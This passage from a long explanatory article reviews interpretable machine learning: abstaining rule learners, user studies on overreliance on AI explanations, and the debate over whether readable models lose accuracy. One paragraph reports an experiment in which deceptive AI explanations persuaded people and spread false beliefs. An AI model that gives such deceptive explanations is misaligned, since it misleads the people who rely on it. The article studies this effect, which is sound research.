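But the ignorance does not measure how reliable a rule is. An applicant who earns 17,000 is below the soft zone, so the low-income leaf fires at full strength and the ignorance is zero. The program would still give the single label "default" if only 55% of the borrowers in that leaf had defaulted, or if the leaf contained very few borrowers. The output would include the 55%, so a careful reader could notice it, but the prediction set would look as decisive as one from a much better rule.

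The way the program combines evidence also affects its average ignorance. The method treats each source as independent, but a leaf and the branches above it rely on many of the same conditions. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined evidence from the whole deep tree, average ignorance was 0.07% and the program almost never abstained. When they used only the leaves, average ignorance was about 23%.

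On 30 datasets, the deep version gave a single label 74% of the time, and its prediction sets contained the true label 92% of the time. A neural network with a standard method for producing prediction sets reached 95%, but its sets were larger, and larger sets are more likely to contain the true label.

### Scoring a model that can abstain

A good abstaining model declines the cases it would have got wrong. To test this, researchers rank the predictions from most to least confident. They let the model answer only the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on, and plot the error rate at each point to get the risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases the model answers, not the share that meet a rule's conditions. The area under the curve is the average error rate across these points, so a lower score is better.

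For example, suppose a model gets three out of four predictions right, an accuracy of 75%, and its error rate is measured after each prediction, starting with the most confident. If it is least confident about the wrong prediction, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it is most confident about the wrong prediction, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52.

Averaged over the 30 datasets and multiplied by 100, the scores were 9.2 for the deep version of FERL, 17.3 for a compact version with about six rules, and 6.3 for a random forest. The scores differ partly because some models make fewer mistakes. With random confidence, each model would score about the same as its overall error rate, or roughly 17 for the deep version, 22 for the compact one and 13 for the forest. Compared with these baselines, confidence cut the score by almost half for the deep version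 but by only about a fifth for the compact one. CART, a standard decision tree, scored 19.9 with an error rate of about 20%, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding when to abstain.

These scores depend only on the order of the predictions. The deep version's confidence figures were poor, differing from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. Someone could use them to decide which tenth of the cases to send to a person, but "80% confident" does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

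A change in the data is a harder test. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez set up two kinds of prediction set to contain the true label 90% of the time, then added random noise to every feature. At one noise level, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%. Ordinary sets based on the model's class probabilities stayed small, averaging 1.09 labels, and contained the true label only 55% of the time. Sets based on FERL's evidence grew from an average of 1.35 labels to 4.10 and contained the true label 77% of the time, still well short of the 90% target.

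The researchers also left one class out of training and tested whether the model could detect its members as unfamiliar. The features of these cases were mostly within the normal range, so the rules fired as usual and the ignorance score didn't help identify them. A separate score, which checks for unusual values in the features a rule doesn't mention, did better. When the deep version was set to accept 95% of the familiar cases, it rejected 36% of those from the missing class. It accepted the other 64%, which the model could only label incorrectly.

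## What people do when a wrong answer comes with an explanation

If a model labels every case, people have to reject the wrong labels themselves. Following a wrong prediction is called overreliance. In many experiments, explanations made people follow the model more often without making them better at noticing its mistakes, although designers often hope that explanations will reduce overreliance by giving people something to examine.

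Explanations can improve decisions overall even when they lead people to follow more wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applicants, and a loan officer follows 70% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The officer makes 56 correct decisions by following the model and 8 by overruling it, for a total of 64. Now suppose that with explanations, the officer follows 80% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. The total rises to 64 + 6 = 70, although the officer now catches 6 of the model's mistakes instead of 8.

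With two possible labels, the general formula is

share of correct decisions = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

where *p* is the model's accuracy, *r* is the share of its right labels that the person follows, and *w* is the share of its wrong labels that the person follows. If *r* and *w* both rise by *x*, the share of correct decisions rises by (2*p* − 1)*x*. This is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. To find out whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers, researchers therefore need to measure *r* and *w* separately, and not all of them do.

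### Experiments with rules

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. All of them saw a computer's advice. One group of 15 also saw a rule giving the point at which the advice would change, another group saw two similar past cases, and the third saw no explanation.

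The advice was right 66.7% of the time. The errors arose because some of the system's thresholds were slightly off. The true rule called for a higher dose at temperatures above 26 degrees, for instance, but the system's threshold was 31. On a 28-degree day, the system could apply its rule correctly and explain it clearly but still give the wrong advice. Participants learned after each of 18 practice decisions whether they had chosen correctly, so they had a chance to discover where the system went wrong.

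In the 30 test decisions that followed, people who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation (p = .049, just under the usual cut-off of .05). This result is fragile because van der Waa and colleagues left out one person in the rule group, who followed the advice only a third of the time, and they acknowledge that this changed the outcome. The effect of the past cases was clearer (p < .001). Neither kind of explanation led to significantly better decisions, though groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest improvement. The totals include both right and wrong advice that people followed, so they don't directly show how much of the increase was overreliance.

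A companion experiment with 45 other people tested how well they understood the system. Those who saw rules were better at naming the factor that had decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. They still rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no explanation did. Across all participants, these ratings were essentially uncorrelated with success at predicting the system's advice (*r* = −0.007). Several people said they wanted to know why a rule held, which the explanations did not cover.

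Van der Waa and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, whereas Cau and Spano (2026) generated theirs with the anchors method, which looks for conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same label. Their study, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group saw no prediction, one saw a random forest's prediction, and four saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations were anchors, similar past applications, the contribution of each feature, or counterfactuals, which show changes to the application that would have produced the opposite label. The accuracy of people's decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than feature contributions.

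The forest was wrong about three of the eight applications. Among the 240 people who saw its predictions, the share who followed each one was as follows:

| The forest's prediction | Its stated confidence | Share of people who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90.4% |
| Right | High | 85.4% |
| Right | Low | 71.2% |
| Right | Low | 56.2% |
| Right | Low | 44.2% |
| Wrong | High | 85.4% |
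| Wrong | High | 72.9% |
| Wrong | Low | 72.1% |

On average, people followed 77% of the wrong predictions and 69% of the right ones. Their decisions were correct 52% of the time, whereas following the forest every time would have made them correct 62.5% of the time.

This doesn't mean that people prefer wrong advice, because two of the three wrong predictions came with high confidence, compared with two of the five right ones, and high confidence more than tripled the odds that someone would follow a prediction. Participants also read that the model was 83% accurate, which was its accuracy on the test data, but Cau and Spano deliberately chose applications on which it did worse. The table combines people who saw explanations with people who saw only the prediction, so it doesn't show how anchors in particular affected overreliance. With only three wrong predictions, the results also depend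 heavily on which applications the researchers chose.

The people who saw an anchor also saw its precision, which had a target of 95% or more. Precision measures the rule's agreement with the model, but someone unfamiliar with the method could easily mistake it for the chance that the decision is right. Twelve people described the rules as useful and easy to understand, while another 12 found them unclear, often because they included no reasoning.

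*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, describes two earlier experiments that compared three styles of explanation. Inductive explanations show similar examples, abductive ones highlight the parts of the input that best account for the label, and deductive ones apply general rules to the case. In one experiment, 659 people identified handwritten digits, and in the other, 665 people judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

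On the digits, when the model was confident, deductive explanations lowered people's odds of a correct answer to about 0.3 times the odds without an explanation. It's unclear why, since people who saw these explanations did not agree with the model significantly more often, and Cau and colleagues call for more research. One possible reason is that the deductive explanations described the images in words, while the other two styles used pictures. Accuracy did not drop in this way on the reviews. When the model was uncertain about a review, all three styles made people more likely to agree with the model.

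Examples were the most consistently persuasive style of explanation, and when the model was confident but wrong, they clearly reduced people's accuracy on the digits. Most people can read a digit or a short review without help, so the results may not carry over to harder decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment.

### Explanations in prose

Language models can explain a prediction with a paragraph instead of a rule, and users can ask for that paragraph to be neutral or persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each combination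 of task and condition had 40 people, and each person made 20 decisions and saw the correct answer after each one.

Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, but accuracy did not change significantly. Reliance tapered off when the explanations were extremely persuasive, although the researchers had expected more persuasive wording to increase it further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious. Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

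Accuracy could have stayed flat for two reasons. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people followed five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, accuracy would rise by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Or people may have followed more of the wrong predictions specifically. Marusich and colleagues found that wrong predictions accounted for much of the extra reliance, but they planned this analysis only after seeing the main results, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall increase.

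In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) planned to look at right and wrong advice separately. They showed 240 people listings for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave its opinion on every listing, and half the participants also saw a short written explanation. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them, as judged by three car experts.

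| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Overall accuracy rose by about 2.9 percentage points, which matches the formula (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9). The improvement came from people following an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

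The small fall in overruling was not statistically significant. Each person saw only about four listings on which the AI was wrong, so explanations might still have slightly improved or worsened people's ability to catch mistakes. Nobody learned whether their decisions were correct, so they couldn't work out when to distrust the AI.

Mishra and colleagues tested another way to make the advice more transparent. They showed half the participants the AI's separate opinions based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, as well as its overall opinion. When the two agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0%, compared with 70.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). But the researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its two opinions agreed or not. By the Bayesian reasoning in the previous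 section, the agreement should not have changed anyone's mind. People seem to have treated it as independent confirmation, although both opinions came from the same model. When the two opinions conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

People notice some faults in an explanation. In an experiment that Danry and colleagues published in 2025, 1,192 people judged news headlines with the help of an AI. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and did more to spread false beliefs than a wrong verdict alone. But they were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reason given, even if true, did not support the verdict.

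Readers can therefore catch some bad arguments by checking whether the reasons support the conclusion. This check helps little with a rule-based model, because its reasons do lead to its labels, even when the labels are wrong.

### Bad reasons for right answers

Explanations can also do harm when the model is right. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen answers were right, but six of the right answers came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the students had to find the odd word out. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

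Students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. Their confidence hardly differed, which suggests they didn't realise anything was wrong. However, each puzzle had a fixed explanation, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder. The study also began with nine right answers in a row to build trust, so the order could have affected the results. A better test would give different students different explanations for the same puzzle.

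Cabitza and colleagues contrast this with the "white-box paradox", in which a convincing explanation leads people to accept a wrong answer. The same system can also have the first problem, in which a poor explanation reduces the benefit people get from right labels.

Bad explanations may also affect people after they stop using the AI. In 2024, Spitzer and colleagues published an experiment in which 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave incorrect explanations for correct advice. The incorrect explanations made the people and the AI less successful together. They also taught people faulty ways of doing the task, which made them perform worse when they later worked alone. Measuring only whether people accept the AI's answers would miss this. For example, a trainee loan officer who follows the AI's correct advice to refuse a loan makes the right decision, but may then apply the AI's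 bad reason to other applicants.

### Why a rule can be convincing

One possible cause of overreliance is that people judge rules by qualities that have little to do with how often the rules are right. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments from people who compared pairs of rules. The participants showed no strong preference for short rules, although machine learning researchers often assume that people prefer them. On some datasets, participants slightly preferred longer rules.

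Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the appeal of longer rules to several known biases. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, someone might think a borrower is more likely to lose their job and default than to default. This can't be true, because everyone who loses their job and defaults also defaults. The longer description seems more likely because it makes a better story, and extra conditions may make a rule more convincing in the same way.

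A preference for longer rules is sometimes reasonable, though. Adding a condition to a rule can't increase its coverage, but it can raise its precision. Suppose 60% of borrowers with two missed payments default, and 85% of those who also have a low income do. The longer rule is then a better reason to expect a default. The preference does harm when the added detail makes the rule more convincing without making it more precise. A redundant condition, which never changes a label, could have this effect.

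Another bias comes from the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Missed payments fit most people's idea of someone who will default, so a rule that mentions them may be convincing whether its precision is 0.85 or 0.55. People also give more weight to things they have heard of, which is called the recognition heuristic. This could make a rule about a familiar feature, such as income, more persuasive than an equally precise rule about an obscure financial ratio.

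These biases could explain why people accept a wrong label that comes with a plausible rule, but the comparisons of rules don't prove it, because participants rated how convincing the rules were and did not use them to make decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with law students comes closer to showing this. The features in the rules strongly affected whether the students would trust the same model, but the students judged the model as a whole, not individual predictions.

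The insulin experiments suggest a further cause. A rule gives people one specific fact about the system, such as the temperature at which its advice changes. They may mistake knowing this fact for a broader understanding, including a sense of when the system is likely to be wrong. This would fit people's high ratings of their own understanding. However, the experiments on understanding and on following advice had different participants, so Van der Waa and colleagues could not test whether those who felt they understood the system were the ones who followed it too often.

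### The cost of checking

People may also follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They could accept the AI's answer or check it by solving the maze themselves, which took a lot of work if the maze was large.

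Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. When the maze was easy, an explanation saved little effort and made little difference. Explanations that were hard to follow also helped less. Paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance too, which supports the idea that they were weighing effort against reward. If so, overreliance is partly a reasonable choice by someone with limited time, and designers can reduce it by making mistakes easier to find.

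The maze results are good evidence for Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only as far as they let people verify an answer. The insulin rules allowed much less checking than a route through a maze. A participant could check that the temperature was 28 degrees but could confirm the threshold of 31 only by remembering the feedback from practice.

Mishra and colleagues interpret their results this way. Their explanations described how the AI had estimated the price, but gave people no extra evidence about the car. The prices of comparable cars would have given a buyer something to check, but the experiment did not test explanations that included them.

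A study of mushroom picking also suggests that explanations can help. In 2024 Leichtmann and colleagues reported on 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival who walked through an artificial forest and used an app to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Some visitors saw only the app's classification. Others also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the classification and pictures of similar mushrooms. The second group was better at judging which mushrooms were edible and at deciding which ones to pick.

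This fits the verifiability argument, because visitors could compare the example pictures with the mushroom in front of them. But the visitors who saw explanations saw both kinds, so the experiment can't show which kind helped or whether visitors made this comparison. Because the explanations were visual, the result also doesn't show that an if-then rule would have worked as well. Examples don't always help. They increased reliance in the insulin experiment without significantly improving decisions, and made people less accurate on some of the handwritten digits.

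Putting the evidence next to the answer is a more direct way to make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with two documents that people could open on the same page with one click. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty. The second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

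| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups used the right verdicts about twice as often as the wrong ones. The explanations didn't significantly change this, although explanations increased reliance in other experiments. The explanations did lead people to read less of the evidence. Some participants used them as summaries, and others compared them with the documents to find errors in the AI's reasoning.

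The documents may have protected people from overreliance, but every group had access to them, so the experiment couldn't test this. Unlike participants in most of the other experiments, these participants could either use the AI's verdict or choose to "do more research", which is easier than declaring the AI wrong. A loan officer with a queue of applicants often can't postpone the decision.

Convenience probably mattered too. Warren and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which the AI provided links to outside sources, and people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, nearly everyone opened some of the evidence. But the researchers had also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, so participants didn't have to check the sources as they would with real web pages.

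### Reasons why the model might be wrong

Most explanations support the model's answer, but a counter-explanation gives reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, an AI that diagnoses bronchitis might add that one of the symptoms could also point to another illness, which gives a doctor a specific alternative to consider.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested counter-explanations with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each version of the experiment had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

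This design distinguishes relying on the AI from agreeing with it, because it shows whether people gave up their own answer for the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors with high trust in it switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust. Trusting the AI because its earlier answers were right could therefore make people less careful with the next one.

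In one version, the AI gave a counter-explanation only when the person's trust was above 8. Among these high-trust decisions, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than without counter-explanations, and final decisions were more accurate. The benefit was smaller when the AI gave a counter-explanation every time. When trust was high and the AI overstated its confidence, constant counter-explanations made decisions worse. People may learn to ignore counter-explanations that come with every answer.

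When trust was low, people often rejected right answers. Showing them supporting explanations, which give reasons for the AI's answer, reduced this by 13% to 31%. Explanations tend to increase reliance, so they can help when people trust a model too little, even though they do harm when people trust it too much. Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

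Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may have come from making people stop and think. In a separate test with the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. This also reduced overreliance, although the pause gave them no new information. A pause would be easy to add to a lender's software, but it can only help if the loan officer knows something that could expose the mistake.

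The method also required participants to report their trust in the AI after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not reliably identify when it was too high or too low. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, so they could adjust their trust as they went along. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and usually never learns whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid.

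## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

If people catch few of a model's mistakes, it matters how many the model makes. Suppose a lender's short rule list correctly judges 78% of applicants and a black box correctly judges 84%. The list then makes six more wrong decisions per 100 applicants, though people can read the reason for each one. If both models correctly judge 80%, the lender gives up no accuracy by choosing the readable list. Researchers have argued for 25 years about which of these situations is normal.

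### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's answer

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman, who co-developed the CART decision tree and invented random forests, argued that simple and interpretable functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", and gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*).

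Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. His models with 27 to 36 features all did equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks Hoadley's experience is the norm. In 2019 she urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that very small models do about as well as black boxes on most problems with tabular data (records in rows and columns) and noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if two people with the same recorded features can turn out differently, as when one repays a loan and the other defaults. Rudin came to this view while predicting manhole fires in New York, where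 no complex method improved on logistic regression. The power company's engineers could understand the logistic models, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "simple" model. Rudin suspects that Breiman meant only linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to raise or lower a risk score steadily with age, but the risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. CART chooses one split at a time, without checking whether another combination of splits would make a better tree. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including trees that modern programs optimise as a whole. Breiman and Rudin could both be right about the models they had in mind.

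*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a lending dataset on which readable models predicted default about as accurately as black boxes. FICO released the dataset for a competition on explaining black boxes, and the organisers believed that no model of it could be both readable and accurate. A readable model that adds up scores for groups of features reached 73.8% accuracy, and a single tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. A random forest reached 69.7%, a neural network 72.2%, boosted trees 72.3% and logistic regression 73.1%. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test set to another, so most of these differences are too small to be meaningful.

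However, the models relied on different features. When the researchers scrambled an outside estimate of each applicant's risk, the boosted trees' loss (a measure of error) rose by 18%, while the additive model's rose by only 1%. Two equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and their accuracy would not help anyone choose between those reasons.

### How noise makes room for simple models

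Breiman himself supplied the idea that Rudin uses against him. He noticed that many datasets have many different models with about the same error, and named this the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set contains all these models:

Rashomon set = every model *f* of a given kind with error(*f*) ≤ lowest error of that kind + ε

Here ε is the amount of extra error that someone is willing to ignore, such as one percentage point. Rudin and colleagues argue that noise tends to make this set large, in four steps:

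1. **Noise makes measured errors less reliable.** If a model is wrong with probability *e*, its error rate on *n* cases has a standard deviation of √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). With 500 cases, this is about one percentage point for a model that is wrong 5% of the time and two points for one that is wrong 30% of the time.
2. **Overfitting becomes easier.** A flexible model can fit accidents of the training sample, which don't recur in new cases.
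3. **The analyst simplifies.** Tests on held-out data reveal the overfitting, so the analyst switches to a simpler kind of model.
4. **More of the remaining models are nearly as good as the best.** Among simpler models, those within ε of the lowest error make up a larger share of the total.

A second argument shows why a large Rashomon set can contain many simple models. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. A ball of radius δ centred on a complex model therefore contains a simple model, and if the ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is nearly as accurate as the best model. If ten such balls fit inside the set without overlapping, the set contains at least ten accurate simple models.

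In an invented example, a decision tree for 2,000 borrowers has two neighbouring leaves with 20 borrowers each. In one leaf 11 defaulted, and in the other 9 did. If the tree labels the first leaf "default" and the second "repay", it is right about 22 of these 40 people. Merging the leaves makes the tree simpler but right about only 20, which adds two mistakes, or 0.1% of all borrowers. The difference between 11 and 9 could easily be chance. Without noise, all 20 borrowers in one leaf would default and all 20 in the other would repay, so merging the leaves would add 20 mistakes, or 1% of all borrowers.

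### Approximation and estimation

Statistical learning theory describes the same trade-off by splitting a model's error into three parts:

error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from these features. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model of the chosen kind. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the lender to short rule lists can't reduce the approximation error and often increases it, but it usually reduces the estimation error because a smaller set of models is less likely to overfit the sample.

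Suppose the noise is 18%. A short rule list might have an approximation error of 2.5 points and an estimation error of 0.5, while a flexible model might have the reverse. Both would be wrong 21% of the time. With a hundred times as many records, the estimation error might fall to 0.1 points for the list and 0.3 for the flexible model. The list would then be wrong 20.6% of the time and the flexible model 18.8%, so choosing the list for its readability would give up 1.8 points of accuracy.

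Restricting a model's size sometimes makes it more accurate on real data. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested their rule learner, FERL, on records of 462 people from a heart disease study. The medium-sized version was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the much larger deep version, which probably overfitted.

But a complex model can still have a low estimation error. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees grown on different resamples of the data, so the noise that individual trees fit tends to cancel out. An analyst who sees overfitting in step 3 could therefore switch to a forest instead of a simpler model.

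### Where the Rashomon argument can fail

The argument depends on noise in the labels. If a complicated function determines every label exactly, the Rashomon set can be very small. A black box is such a function, because it always gives the same input the same label. This is why Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off when someone copies a black box with a simple surrogate, even if there is none in predicting the real outcome. If a five-rule surrogate copies a lender's black box badly, the lender can't conclude that five rules are too few to predict default. A new list trained on borrowers' actual outcomes might do as well as the black box. (Noise isn't the only source of a large Rashomon set. Almost any method can classify the handwritten digits in a standard dataset called MNIST, because the classes are far apart.)

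More data also weakens the argument. With a million cases, the standard deviation in step 1 falls to about 0.05 percentage points for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. The outcomes are as noisy as before, but the analyst can distinguish many real patterns from chance ones and has less reason to simplify.

Whether simple models can approximate complex ones depends on the shape of the problem. Rudin and colleagues argue that they can, noting that a single tree can reproduce any boosted ensemble of trees exactly. But that tree may be far too deep to read, and its existence doesn't prove that a shallow tree comes close. In an artificial dataset called twonorm, the ideal boundary between the classes is a flat surface that cuts diagonally across 20 features. Rules that test one feature at a time can only approximate this boundary with a staircase. The deep version of FERL classified 85.8%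 of cases correctly, against 97.7% for logistic regression, which can represent the diagonal directly. In another artificial dataset, banana, the classes form two interlocking crescents, and FERL reached 89.8% against 57.1% for logistic regression.

Even when an accurate simple model exists, an algorithm may fail to find it. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples. Newer programs do better. GOSDT found the seven-leaf FICO tree in about eight seconds, and TreeFARMS lists every small tree whose score is close to the best. A study that compares black boxes only with CART could therefore overstate how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

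The result also depends on ε. A lender that decides a million applications a year makes 10,000 more mistakes with a model that is one percentage point less accurate, even if both models belong to the same Rashomon set.

### A comparison on 30 datasets

In August 2026 Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared readable models and black boxes on 30 tabular datasets. These are some of the average accuracies:

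| Model | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, compact version | 6 rules | 77.8% |
| CART | 175 leaves | 79.8% |
| Logistic regression | Weights on the features | 81.1% |
| FERL, deep version | 143 leaves | 83.2% |
| Gradient boosting | Large ensemble | 85.6% |
| Random forest | Large ensemble | 86.6% |

The deep version of FERL was the most accurate rule learner, but it was 3.4 points less accurate than the forest. Using only six rules lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Larger rule models were not always more accurate. A method called FIGS averaged 80.6% with 28 leaves, which was more accurate than CART with 175 leaves.

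These gaps seem larger when expressed as error rates than as accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The six-rule model's accuracy is likewise about 90% of the forest's, but it is wrong 22.2% of the time and the forest 13.4%, so it makes about two thirds more mistakes.

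The average also combines very different problems. Some of the datasets are about people's health or credit, where outcomes are noisy. Others involve recognising handwritten digits, speech sounds or shapes, where the right answer is usually clear. Grouping the results that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give for individual datasets produces these averages:

| Datasets | FERL, medium version (43 rules on average) | Logistic regression | FERL, deep version |
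|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on health, credit and contraceptive use | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| 8 on recognising digits, sounds, shapes and images | 80.6% | 85.5% | 87.5% |

On the first group, the deep version was less than one point more accurate than the medium version, and logistic regression was slightly better than both. On the second group, the deep version was almost seven points more accurate than the medium one. This difference fits Rudin's argument, but noise may not be the only cause, because none of the datasets in the first group has more than 1,473 records, while most in the second have thousands. The results for individual datasets also cover only readable models, so they don't show whether the forest's lead disappears on the noisy datasets.

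### Additive models

The 30-dataset comparison left out the readable models that tend to do best in this debate. A generalized additive model, like the one that Caruana's team fitted to the pneumonia records, calculates a score from a separate curve for each feature:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. When the curves can bend, risk can fall with age and then level off, and a reader can still see the effect of age on one graph.

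Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model's settings extensively, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability.

This is consistent with the forest's lead in the other comparison, because the two studies tested different readable models on different datasets, and flexible curves can capture patterns that neither a short rule list nor a straight line can. A strict trade-off would mean that every gain in readability reduces accuracy. One readable model that matches the black boxes refutes this, even if most readable models do worse.

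Additive models have a blind spot of their own. Suppose a label should be 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true. The score must then be high for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and low for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But

[*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0)] + [*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1)] = [*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0)] + [*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. The two high scores can't add up to the same total as the two low ones, so no choice of curves works. A tree with four leaves solves the problem easily. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise concludes that additive models perform worse when complex interactions between features dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, as Caruana's team did, but each pair is another graph to read.

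Accuracy can also vary a lot among interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, clearly outperformed trees and linear models. For choosing between two labels, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and the results of most other methods overlapped. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up. It does show that a lender who gets poor predictions of a number from one interpretable method may do better with another, without switching to a black box.

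### Foundation models for tables

Black-box models have also improved. For years the strongest models for tabular data were usually boosted trees, but neural networks called tabular foundation models have now overtaken them on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one that was trained on a vast number of artificial datasets. A lender would give it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and it would predict the applicant's outcome without further training. On TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets, it beat tuned ensembles of boosted trees about 80% of the time.

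In tests by the industry research firm AIMultiple, LimiX-2, a newer model, had the highest average AUC, 0.937, on small datasets with only numeric features. Logistic regression was not far behind at 0.912, but it fell to 0.775 on small datasets that mixed feature types.

These results challenge Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. A network trained on artificial datasets may learn which patterns are common in tables, which would reduce its estimation error without making it simpler. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, and neither benchmark separates noisy problems from clean ones. TabPFN-3 could win most of its comparisons on loan data by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and a good additive model might then still belong to the same Rashomon set.

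It may also be possible to make part of a foundation model readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of a model called TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of the training labels:

prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

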